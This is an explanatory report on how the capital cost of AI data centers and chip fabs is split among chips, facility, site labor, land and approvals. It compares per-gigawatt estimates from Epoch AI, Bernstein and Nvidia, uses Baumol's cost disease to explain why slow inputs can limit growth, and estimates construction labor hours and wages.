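# Labor, land and approvals in the capital cost of data centers and chip fabs

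## What is being counted, and why would a cost share say anything about speed?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It differs from an older data center mainly in its chips. Web hosting and databases run on general-purpose processors, while AI runs on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy write in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that these chips are the most costly item in an AI data center, and that such a center also needs much denser power, more advanced cooling and faster networking than an older one.

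The chips come from fabs, factories that make semiconductors on thin discs called silicon wafers. The wafers pass repeatedly through machines, called process tools, that print, etch, coat and measure them. Asian firms, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of Korea, run most of the fabs that matter for AI, and a plant for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, as Carpinelli and colleagues note.

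Capital cost is the one-time spending needed to bring a plant into service. It excludes yearly running costs such as electricity and staff. In a data center, capital cost is split between IT equipment (servers, chips, storage and network gear) and the facility, which is everything else (the building, electrical gear and cooling). In a fab, process tools take the place of IT equipment, and the facility includes the cleanroom. Both also have soft costs, which cover design, permits, legal work, insurance, financing and a reserve for unexpected costs. A cost share is one input's cost divided by the total, at the prices of the time. If site labor costs $4 billion in a $40 billion plant, its cost share is 10%.

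Engineers rate a fab by the wafers it can process in a month, but they rate a data center by electric power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The unit looks odd for a building that sells computation. Floor area is a poor guide, though, because one rack of AI servers can draw as much power as many racks of older ones, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. What stays put is the amount of electricity the site can deliver to its computers and then carry away as heat. Most of the facility's cost also follows the megawatts, since more power takes more cable, more switchgear, more cooling and more people to install it all. (Some developers quote only the power that reaches the computers and others the draw of the whole site, so two figures for the same campus need not agree.)

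### The scale of the spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion. The total is roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier, according to New York Times reporting relayed in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Together with Oracle, they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, double the figure of a year before. Murugaboopathy's *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026) reports that this spending exceeded the cash the five businesses generated, for the first time in data going back to 2011. In their most recent quarter, the five spent about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment,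 according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

These totals are only a rough measure of spending on AI data centers. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald records for the company's third quarter. The totals also exclude fabs, which chipmakers build at their own expense. Alphabet reports that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. That 35% includes most of the spending on site labor, land and approvals, but also a great deal of manufactured equipment.

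In the same round of earnings, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, though not for lack of money or customers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, and she blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers for a quarter in which Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Hood's quoted remarks don't make clear whether chips, buildings or power came late, but Microsoft could not turn all of its budget into computing capacity on schedule.

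### Baumol's cost disease

The usual way to think about a process in which some parts improve and others don't comes from two Princeton economists, William Baumol and William Bowen, who asked in the 1960s why performing arts organizations were always short of money. They observed that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players about three hours of combined labor. Nobody had managed to reduce that labor by much, while over the same generations manufacturers had repeatedly cut the labor in a typical product. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* reproduces their passage on the quartet.

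The quartet's wages have to rise even though its hours of work stay the same. In Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, the quartet competes for workers with a semiconductor company and other employers, and has to raise pay to keep its cellist from leaving for a better job. The concert therefore costs more, although nothing about it has changed. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in an extract on Quotables (2019), calculate that a performance of a Beethoven quartet was 23 times as expensive in 2010 as in 1826, measured by the other goods and services that people gave up for it. They think "disease" is the wrong word, because the rise came entirely from society getting better at making everything else.

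Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a general argument. Suppose output per hour rises 2% a year in one sector and not at all in another, and wages rise 2% a year in both because workers can move between them. In the first sector, higher output offsets the higher wage, so unit cost stays constant. In the second, unit cost rises 2% a year along with wages, which doubles it in 35 years and increases it without limit after that.

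The effect depends on whether people can do without the slow sector's product. If they can, they buy less of it, as in Baumol's examples of hand-made pottery and stately houses. If they can't or won't, the slow sector takes up a growing share of spending and of the workforce. If the two sectors' outputs stay in the same ratio, nearly everyone ends up working in the slow sector and growth of the whole economy falls towards zero. The slow sector therefore limits overall growth, an idea Jones (2025) summarizes as a limit set by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

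Coey (2025) gives a small example of how severe the limit can be. An economy makes only houses and computer code, people want them in equal amounts, and half the workers make each. Productivity in coding then grows forever while productivity in house-building stays the same. Workers move from coding to building until almost all of them are building houses. Output doubles and then stops growing. Coey's purpose is to warn against relying on this result, which assumes that nothing can substitute for a house. Even partial substitutes can weaken the limit. He also points out that measured growth can stall in a world that has become enormously richer in everything the fast sector makes.

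Baumol's argument also needs care when applied to construction. He put an activity in the slow class when the labor is itself the product, as in a live performance or a school lesson. He contrasted this with an air conditioner, whose buyer neither knows nor cares how much labor went into it. People renting computing power don't care how many electricians wired the building either. By that test, site labor belongs with manufacturing, and its slow progress comes from how people have built for decades and still build, so it could change in a way that a string quartet's can't.

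### The compute loop and its slow inputs

The compute loop is the cycle in which AI helps produce chips, energy and data centers, which are then used to run more or better AI. An AI system might help engineers lay out a better chip, raise the fraction of working chips on each wafer, or design a power plant or cooling system. If AI sped up every step, each turn of the loop could be quicker than the last.

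The loop's fast inputs get cheaper per unit of useful output year after year. Chips are the main example, and other manufactured equipment may be another. Slow inputs are hard to automate, and their productivity improves slowly or not at all. For data centers and fabs, these are mainly site labor, land and approvals, which are slow for different reasons.

Electricians and pipefitters do much of the skilled work on these sites. Electricians install high-voltage equipment, backup power and very long runs of cable. Pipefitters install cooling loops or, in a fab, the lines for gases and ultrapure water. They work in spaces that differ from one site to the next, often have to wait for another crew to finish, and need inspectors to approve the result. These conditions are difficult for robots. New workers also take a long time to train, since an American apprenticeship in either trade usually lasts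 four or five years. Raising wages therefore adds few newly qualified workers within a year and mostly draws existing ones away from other projects.

Land is slow in the sense that nobody makes more of it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives it as an example of what AI will not create. Empty land is plentiful, but developers compete for large plots near a strong transmission line, with water and fiber-optic cable within reach and neighbors who will tolerate the project.

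A zoning change or an air-quality permit for backup generators takes time because it can involve public notice, hearings, review by a small staff and sometimes an appeal. AI may help a developer draft the application in an afternoon, but it doesn't shorten a 30-day comment period. Connecting to the grid requires a separate approval. Before connecting a load as large as a city's, a utility has to study whether its lines and power plants can handle it, and other requests may be ahead in the queue. If the network needs a new substation or line, building it requires more land, permits and electricians.

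### A plant with 95 of machines and 5 of labor

A hypothetical plant costs 100, of which 95 pays for machines and 5 for labor. Every such plant needs the same machines and the same hours of work.

| Case | Machines | Labor | Total | Labor's cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Wages triple | 95 | 15 | 110 | 14% |
| Machines become ten times cheaper | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 34% |
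| Both | 9.5 | 15 | 24.5 | 61% |
| Machines become a hundred times cheaper, wages unchanged | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 84% |

If labor is 5% of a plant's cost and machines are the rest, tripling wages, which would be an extreme change in any labor market, makes the plant only 10% more expensive. A tenfold fall in machine prices makes the plant about seven times cheaper and raises labor's share to about a third, with wages unchanged. Tripling wages at that point would make the plant 69% more expensive. If wages stay the same and machine prices fall tenfold again, the plant becomes only about two and a half times cheaper. However cheap the machines become, labor still costs 5% of the original total, so the plant can't become more than twenty times cheaper than it was at the start unless wages fall.

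The result depends on what "cheaper" means. In the table, the machines for one plant fall in price. Chips often improve differently, with a new chip costing about as much as the old one and drawing about as much power but doing ten times the work. The plant still costs 100, including 5 for labor, but each unit of computing needs a tenth of the labor it needed before. Labor, the slow input, has become more productive without any electrician working faster, and its cost share has not changed.

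### Two intuitions

The 5% in the table can seem too small to matter. Companies that have just doubled their capital spending in a year would probably not cancel a plant over a 10% rise in its cost. They can outbid almost anyone for electricians because electricians are such a small part of the bill. A small share also limits the gain from making an input free. In the essay that Conversable Economist summarizes, Jones asks what would happen if AI made all software free. The boost would be modest because software is about 2% of the American economy. Likewise, free labor in the toy plant would save only 5.

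The opposite reaction is that the weakest part of a system limits the whole. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in the cold. The price of the seals had nothing to do with how much depended on them. Jones (2026) gives a less dramatic example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

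Both reactions can be right about the same plant, because a cost share measures what a builder pays for an input, not what the builder loses by going without it. Free labor would save the builder 5, but without electricians, machines worth 95 would sit unused. The first reaction therefore holds only if money can increase the supply of the slow input, or at least draw it away from other uses. That is plausible up to a point for electricians but much less so for permits, since a developer usually can't pay three times the fee to get a decision in a third of the time. And if a region has ten crews, each plant occupies one of them for a year, and no more can be hired from elsewhere, the region gets ten plants a year whether the machines for each plant cost 95 or 9.5.

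## Where does the money for a one-gigawatt AI data center go?

Estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data center range from about $30 billion to $60 billion. IT equipment accounts for 58% to 84% of the total, depending on the estimate, and the facility accounts for the rest. Site labor, land and approvals are almost entirely facility costs, so they can make up a much larger share of the total if the facility's share is 42% than if it is 16%.

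Most of the estimates start from Nvidia's NVL72, a rack, or tall cabinet, that holds 72 GPUs along with ordinary processors, switches and liquid cooling. The GB200 version uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Vera Rubin is the next generation. An estimator works out how many racks a gigawatt can power, multiplies by the price of a rack, and adds the cost of the facility around them.

### The main estimates

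Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI, publishes the most openly documented figures. Its *Methodology* gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works such as substations. Epoch's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used $44 billion, with $30 billion for servers and networking and $14 billion for the rest.

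The broker Bernstein estimated in autumn 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It priced each GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure to house and power it. GPUs account for 39% of the total, networking for about 13%, ordinary processors for 3% and storage for just over 1%. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third, which leaves roughly a tenth for land and the building.

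Bernstein repeated the analysis for Vera Rubin in June 2026. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports the result as $47.3 billion per gigawatt, with $32.3 billion for 3,557 racks and about $15 billion for everything else. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, also gave a figure of $47 billion. But his rack count and rack price are identical to Bernstein's, so he was probably repeating its estimate rather than confirming it.

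Nvidia's own estimates are higher. It told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has since put the cost at $50 billion, including land, power, the building shell and cooling as well as the computers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He was introducing a product meant to get computers running sooner, and a high cost per gigawatt supports the argument that idle computers are expensive.

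According to Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), IT accounts for about 80% of the capital cost of current AI data centers, a share projected to rise to 84% with Rubin chips. The paper's own financial model instead uses Epoch's split, which puts IT at around 70%.

| Estimate | Chips | Power counted | Total, $ billion per GW | IT equipment | Facility | IT share |
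|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | One figure for all | Servers only | 44 | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | One figure for all | All IT equipment | 38 | 26 | 12 | 68% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | GB200 | Whole site | 35 | 20 | 15 | 58% |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Vera Rubin | Whole site | 47 | 32 | 15 | 68% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 50–60 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 50 | – | – | – |
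| Bank of America | Current / Rubin | Not stated | – | – | – | 80% / 84% |

(The dollar split for Bernstein's 2025 estimate follows from its costs per rack. Land is in the facility column wherever the estimator includes it.)

### Why the totals differ

Estimates differ partly because they use the power of the servers alone, of all the IT equipment or of the whole site. Epoch estimates that all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much power as the AI servers alone. Dividing its old figure of $44 billion per gigawatt by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the apparent fall to $38 billion seems to come almost entirely from switching from server power to IT power. The whole site draws about 1.3 times as much power as the IT equipment, so the same data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

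Bernstein's one gigawatt covers the whole site's power use. In its 2026 estimate, the racks use about 78% of that power, and its 2025 figures imply a similar share. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, which would draw 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts at 120 to 130 kilowatts each.

On that common basis, Epoch's estimate is about $20 billion for IT equipment and $9 billion for the facility, and Bernstein's 2025 estimate is about $20 billion and $15 billion. The estimates differ only in the cost of the facility, which includes the slow inputs.

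Power generation explains up to about $2 billion of the $6 billion gap. Bernstein includes that amount, about 6% of its total, for generators and turbines, while Epoch AI assumes a site that takes all its power from the grid. The difference is smaller if some of Bernstein's $2 billion is for ordinary backup generators. Soft costs may also explain part of the gap. Epoch takes its facility cost from an index by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend that excludes professional fees, site works and the owner's own expenses. Epoch adds land, substations and fiber-optic links, but includes no line for design or legal work. Its figure is therefore lower partly because it omits some of the slow inputs.

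The cost also depends on the generation of chips. Bernstein thought Nvidia's high range in 2025 reflected later, more expensive generations, and Bernstein's own estimate for Vera Rubin has since come out close to Huang's $50 billion. Much of the increase is in memory. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million, including $3.96 million for the GPUs and about $3.2 million for memory and storage. At historical prices, the memory and storage would have cost about $2 million. Bernstein attributes the difference to an expected tripling in the price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each GPU, by the time the racks ship in volume in 2027. Across 3,557 racks, the difference comes to more than $4 billion per gigawatt, but this figure depends on a price forecast in a highly volatile market.

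The price of a given amount of computing power also depends on who sells it. Some cloud companies design their own AI chips, which avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit. Bernstein thinks this would save about 19% of the cost of the whole data center. Because the saving comes from the IT equipment, the facility's share would rise from 42% to about half even though its cost stayed the same. Large customers may also negotiate discounts on Nvidia's chips, but outsiders rarely learn how large they are.

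Bank of America's 80% share for IT equipment is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. If the facility costs $12 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch estimates, an 80% share implies $48 billion of IT equipment and a total of $60 billion, the top of Nvidia's range. If IT equipment costs $26 billion, the same share implies a facility cost of only $6.5 billion, about half of what construction consultants report. For Rubin sites, the bank puts the facility at 16% of the total and Bernstein puts it at 32%, although both are pricing the same generation of chips. Any estimate of site labor based on the facility's share will therefore differ by a factor of two depending on which of these figures it uses.

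### A check against Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, offers a rough test because different companies pay for the facility and the computing equipment. Crusoe, the developer, provides the buildings, substations, gas generators and cooling, reportedly worth $15 billion. Oracle buys the servers and networking.

Epoch compared estimates from six sources for the power capacity of each building at Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Eight such buildings total 1.18 gigawatts, so the facility costs about $12.7 billion per gigawatt. That is between Epoch's implied $9 billion and Bernstein's implied $15 billion, and a little closer to Bernstein's. Crusoe's package includes gas generation, which would tend to raise its cost above that of Epoch's grid-only model. A project's announced value can also include financing or the developer's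 margin.

The cost of the chips is harder to estimate. Plans for the campus call for about 400,000 GPUs, or 5,600 racks. The racks would cost $19 billion at Bernstein's price of $3.4 million each, or $28 billion at $5 million each, a price that would cover more of the networking between racks. The IT share is then 56% to 65%. Bernstein estimates that a site this size could hold about 7,000 racks, which would raise the share to between 61% and 70%. These figures are compatible with Epoch's and Bernstein's shares. An 80% share would require $60 billion of IT equipment on top of Crusoe's $15 billion, or about $150,000 per GPU.

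### Inside the facility

Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* for its 2025 index describes cost data from more than 300 projects in over 20 countries, adjusted to represent a typical air-cooled data center of 30 to 50 megawatts. The costs cover materials, labor, mechanical and electrical equipment, and the contractor's margin and contingency. The index excludes land, utility works and IT equipment, as well as the fees and site works already mentioned.

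EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition uses a 60-megawatt model and gives a North American average of $12.06 per watt, or $12.06 billion per gigawatt. Facilities built for AI cost around 10% more in the United States, largely because of their cooling, which raises the figure to about $13.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

The consultancy had also published average shares for American projects the year before, in *Data centre construction cost trends*. Multiplying the $13.3 billion by those shares gives the last column here.

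| Part of the facility | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Liquid-cooled, $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, including equipment | 54% | 48% | 6.4 |
| Mechanical (mainly cooling), including equipment | 22% | 33% | 4.4 |
| Shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Contractor's site overheads and fees | 10% | 10% | 1.3 |

The shell, meaning the building itself, costs about $1.2 billion, or roughly 3% of the data center's total cost, including computers. Electrical gear costs more than five times as much as the shell. It includes the transformers that step the voltage down, the switchgear that routes and protects the supply, and the batteries that provide power until backup generators start. All four lines of the cost breakdown combine equipment with the labor to install it, so the breakdown doesn't show how much goes to each.

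Liquid cooling changes how the money is divided more than it changes the total. If an air-cooled facility costs 100, a liquid-cooled one of the same capacity costs 110. Mechanical work rises from 22 to about 36, more than the whole increase in the total, while the shell falls from 14 to about 10 because denser racks need less floor for the same power. Some AI sites also save on electrical work. Turner & Townsend note that a training cluster can sometimes tolerate an interruption that a bank's cloud provider can't, and so needs less backup.

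Bernstein's breakdown lists costs by type of equipment. Generators and turbines cost about $2.1 billion (6% of $35 billion), transformers $1.8 billion, and cooling and battery backup about $1.4 billion each. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) ranks them differently, with battery backup the largest facility item after the building structure. Different definitions probably explain some of this discrepancy, as well as why Bernstein's cooling figure is about a third of the $4.4 billion in the table. Bernstein appears to count only the equipment, while Turner & Townsend's mechanical heading also includes pipework and installation.

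The facility cost varies a good deal by location. The 2026 benchmark is $15.01 per watt in Silicon Valley and $10.51 in Dallas, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*. With the AI premium, building in Silicon Valley rather than Dallas adds about $5 billion per gigawatt, or some 13% of a $38 billion plant. The 13% rise in US construction costs in 2026 adds roughly $1.5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's $12 billion estimate uses the previous edition of the index, so it is probably already too low.

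These benchmarks are an uncertain guide to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. In 2025, Turner & Townsend expected large AI campuses to bring economies of scale. In its newer report, the firm warns that bigger projects don't necessarily cost less per watt, because shortages of labor and equipment, complicated designs and tight schedules can offset the savings, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات بين الأسواق الخمسة الأقل تكلفة لبناء مراكز البيانات*.

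### The same plant as a yearly cost

Servers wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. To put both on one footing, an analyst can turn each upfront cost into a level yearly payment with the capital recovery factor:

CRF = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the asset's life in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect. Like a mortgage payment, the factor is the amount paid each year to repay the original dollar, with interest, by the end of year n. When r is zero, the factor is 1/n.

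Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. A discount rate of 9% reproduces both values if servers last about five and a half years and the facility 14, although other combinations would do so too. Applied to Epoch's capital costs per gigawatt:

- IT equipment: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year
- Facility: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year

The IT share rises from 68% of the upfront cost to 80% of the yearly capital cost. (The facility line is slightly too high, because land doesn't wear out. Epoch charges only the return on the money tied up in it.)

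Epoch's full yearly cost is $8.5 billion, which leaves about $0.7 billion for running the site. Most of that is electricity, which comes to roughly $0.6 billion a year under Epoch's assumptions about price and use. Bernstein's electricity estimate is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion, because Bernstein assumes the site runs at full power all year and pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas Epoch assumes 71% use and 8.34 cents.

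The facility's share of yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If IT equipment lasts only three years, Epoch's yearly total rises to about $13 billion, and the facility's $1.6 billion is 12% of it. If the equipment lasts seven years, the total falls to about $7 billion, and the facility's cost stays the same but its share rises to 22%. Construction costs therefore matter less to companies that replace their chips quickly.

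Simple depreciation, which divides the price by the years of use, gives the facility an even smaller share of the annual cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume four years for IT equipment and 15 for the building, power and cooling. With Epoch's capital costs, that gives $6.5 billion a year for IT and $0.8 billion for the facility, an IT share of 89%. The IT share is only 80% when a return on capital is included, because the return adds proportionally more to the cost of long-lived assets. At an annual factor of 0.13, payments on the facility total about 1.8 times its price over 14 years, while payments on a server total only 1.3 times its price. Bernstein's published depreciation of $7.9 billion a year overstates the facility's share because it spreads the entire $47.3 billion over six years, including the cost of a building that will outlast the chips.

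Electricians do most of their work on a data center campus once, but the chips are replaced every few years. Under an agreement in Ohio, for example, Nvidia is guaranteeing the land, power and shell for about 4.25 gigawatts of a campus in Pike County over 20 years, with an option on another 3.75, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Invests $1.5B In SB Energy For OpenAI Data Center*. Nvidia expects the site to go through several generations of its hardware in that time, each worth $150 billion to $200 billion in sales.

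### From cloud sites to AI sites

AI is usually said to have made the computers, rather than the building, the main part of a data center, and racks do now draw far more power. An ordinary cloud rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and a GB200 rack about 120, according to *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the stockbroker Groww. A Vera Rubin rack draws 220. It is less clear how much the split of spending between the computers and the facility has changed, because the facility has also become more expensive. Groww puts its cost at $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 and $11.3 million in 2026, a rise of nearly half.

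The IT share of the cost of an ordinary cloud site around 2020 could plausibly have been anywhere from a half to two-thirds. At $7.7 million per megawatt, the facility behind a 10-kilowatt rack cost $77,000. If the servers in the rack also cost $77,000, the IT share was 50%. If they cost about $165,000, it was 68%, the same as in Epoch's AI data center. Twenty general-purpose servers at $4,000 to $8,000 each, both plausible prices, would cost $80,000 to $160,000. The move to AI may therefore have added anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 percentage points to the IT share.

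In October 2025, TrendForce estimated that servers made up roughly 60% of the capital cost of a typical large AI site, with networking counted separately. It expected that share to rise as companies bought more top-end machines. Epoch, however, finds that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. Its estimate of yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million, in a model based on Nvidia's earlier H100 chips, to $8.5 million in one based on GB200 racks, but the newer model also assumes a site ten times larger and updates several other prices.

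The clearest recent change is in Bernstein's estimates, where the IT share of the cost rises from 58% for GB200 in late 2025 to 68% for Vera Rubin in mid-2026. The facility costs about $15 billion per gigawatt in both estimates. Its share fell by ten points because the racks became more expensive, partly because of the memory shortage. If memory prices fell, the facility's share would rise again, even if the builders' work and earnings stayed the same. A Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times the work of a Blackwell rack, and a gigawatt holds about 60% as many of them, so the same $15 billion facility now houses roughly twice the computing power.

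## How much of a data center's cost is construction labor?

Site labor probably accounts for 3% to 6% of the capital cost of an AI data center, or about $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion per gigawatt. Published cost breakdowns rarely show labor separately, so its share has to be estimated indirectly from builders' payrolls, the hours that crews work on particular sites, and studies of data center jobs in Virginia. Estimates based on these sources differ by a factor of about five.

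The estimates differ partly because they define labor differently. The low end of the range counts the pay and benefits of people working on the site. The high end adds supervision, overheads and profit, which contractors charge on top of each hour worked. Neither counts the pay of the factory workers who make the transformers and chillers.

### Payroll in the official statistics

Mewayz's *Commercial and Institutional Building Construction*, which republishes US Census Bureau figures, lists a payroll of $57.0 billion and receipts of $582.7 billion for commercial building contractors. On these figures, labor seems to be just under 10% of the cost of a building.

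That figure is far too low because these contractors hire other companies to do much of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction of Buildings* notes that they may subcontract part or all of it, usually to specialty trades. An electrician's wages then appear in an electrical contractor's payroll, while the main contractor's receipts include the full charge for the electrical work. Specialty contractors typically spend about 30% of their receipts on payroll.

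Adding up every contractor in one place includes the missing wages but counts subcontracted work twice, once in each company's receipts. Figures from the State of Hawaii allow a correction. Contractors there did $11.9 billion of construction work and paid $3.0 billion in wages, salaries and benefits, or 25%. But $3.0 billion of the $11.9 billion was subcontracted work that had been counted twice. Subtracting it raises labor's share to 34%, and then leaving out office staff lowers the share to about 25%.

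Hawaii's builders put up houses, hotels and roads, whose equipment costs much less than a data center's. Data center owners also buy many of their generators and transformers directly, so those costs may not pass through a contractor's accounts. The 25% to 34% therefore applies to construction work, not the whole facility.

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the state legislature's audit commission, found that construction made up about 20% of data center investment in Virginia between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, while IT and mechanical equipment made up 68%. If labor is 25% to 34% of construction, it is 5% to 7% of total investment. Most of those buildings were probably for cloud computing, so the 20% may not hold exactly for AI data centers.

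### Crews and hours

A second approach is to count the hours worked and multiply by the hourly cost of labor. Peak crew sizes are the easiest numbers to find, but most sites are at their peak for only a few months, so assuming the peak crew works from start to finish would greatly overstate the labor involved. JLARC reports about 1,500 workers at the height of construction on a single building, which takes 12 to 18 months to build. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* gives the same number of workers for a 250,000-square-foot data center, without mentioning a peak or a duration.

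YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People*, estimates the size of the construction crew for a hypothetical 64-megawatt building. Using published industry benchmarks, he assumes 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months, or about 17,200 hours per megawatt. That means an average crew of 317, which is 42% of the peak of about 750.

(The same article cites another study's estimate of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt at peak. The article's own example has nearly 12. At two per megawatt, a gigawatt campus would never need more than 2,000 people, and Abilene needed several times that.)

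Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, estimate that a liquid-cooled AI hall takes 12,000 labor hours per megawatt. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data center supply chains. Their estimate covers only the mechanical and electrical fit-out, when crews install power and cooling, and excludes the groundworks and the shell. For a 50-megawatt hall, they estimate 600,000 hours and a peak crew of about 300. Even if all 300 worked for the whole fit-out, which lasts seven to 11 months, each would have to average at least 42 hours a week, so either the real peak is higher or people are working a lot of overtime.

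The Abilene campus provides a rough check. Bontigui and colleagues put its peak workforce at more than 9,000. If the average workforce was 42% of the peak, as in YazdanPanah's example, and construction lasts two years, the campus takes about 7,600 worker-years, or 6,400 per gigawatt. If the crews work 60 hours a week rather than 40, the total per gigawatt is equivalent to 9,700 worker-years at 40 hours a week.

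*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a lower figure of five worker-years per megawatt, but this is a modeling assumption. The table converts all four estimates using a standard year of 2,080 hours.

| Estimate | What it covers | Hours per MW | Worker-years per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Whole site, assumed | 10,400 | 5,000 |
| Bontigui and colleagues | Fit-out only | 12,000 | 5,800 |
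| YazdanPanah | One 64 MW building | 17,200 | 8,300 |
| Abilene | Derived from peak crew | 13,400–20,100 | 6,400–9,700 |

A gigawatt therefore takes between 6,000 and 10,000 worker-years to build, and 8,000 is a reasonable middle value. Some sources don't make clear whether their megawatts refer to the computers or the whole site, which could shift these numbers by up to 30%.

Estimates of electricians' hours differ more. CSIS estimates 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or about 18% of all hours. Bontigui and colleagues put electricians at 30% to 40%, which would be 5,200 to 6,900 hours per megawatt if the total is 17,200. CSIS took its mix of trades from federal statistics on companies that construct nonresidential buildings. These main contractors subcontract most electrical work and employ few electricians themselves, which makes the higher estimate more believable.

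### What an hour costs

Pay on data center projects averages $39.33 an hour across 40 trades on Skillit, a hiring platform for construction workers (Paoli, 2025, *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*). Benefits add about a third to pay in the Hawaiian figures, which would bring the hourly cost to about $52. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that overtime and site premiums raise an electrician's effective rate to about $63 an hour. Adding a third for benefits would bring that to about $84, if the $63 doesn't already include them.

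Site pay and benefits are 5% to 12% of the cost of Epoch's $12 billion facility. The low end is based on 12,000 hours of fit-out per megawatt at $52 an hour, or $0.6 billion per gigawatt. The high end uses YazdanPanah's 17,200 hours per megawatt at $84 an hour, or $1.4 billion per gigawatt.

An hour of site work costs the owner more than this, because the owner also pays for foremen, cranes, tools, temporary offices and the contractor's profit. Bontigui and colleagues estimate the savings from modular construction, in which factories build whole power and cooling rooms and ship them to the site. They calculate that a fully modular hall needs 7,500 fewer site hours and costs $1.1 million less per megawatt, a saving of $147 for each hour removed. That is only a rough price for an hour of site work, because finishing sooner accounts for some of the saving, while the factory's own labor and the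 module maker's profit reduce the saving. At that price, 17,200 hours per megawatt would cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, or 21% of the facility.

### Virginia's job estimates

JLARC's study also includes a direct estimate of wages. Its consultants at the University of Virginia calculated that data center construction supported an average of 35,000 direct jobs and $2.6 billion in labor income a year from fiscal 2021 to 2023. Of those jobs, 28,000 were in construction, and the other 7,000 were in making or installing IT equipment. If pay was similar in both groups, the construction workers earned about $2.1 billion a year.

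Data center investment in Virginia was $24 billion in fiscal 2023. The construction workers' income equals about 9% of that. It is probably a larger share of average investment over the three years, because investment seems likely to have been lower in the first two.

This is higher than any estimate based on labor hours, and it is probably too high. The consultants used an input-output model, which converts spending into jobs and income using tables of what each industry buys and pays. They didn't count people on sites, so the result depends on how closely data center construction resembles construction in general.

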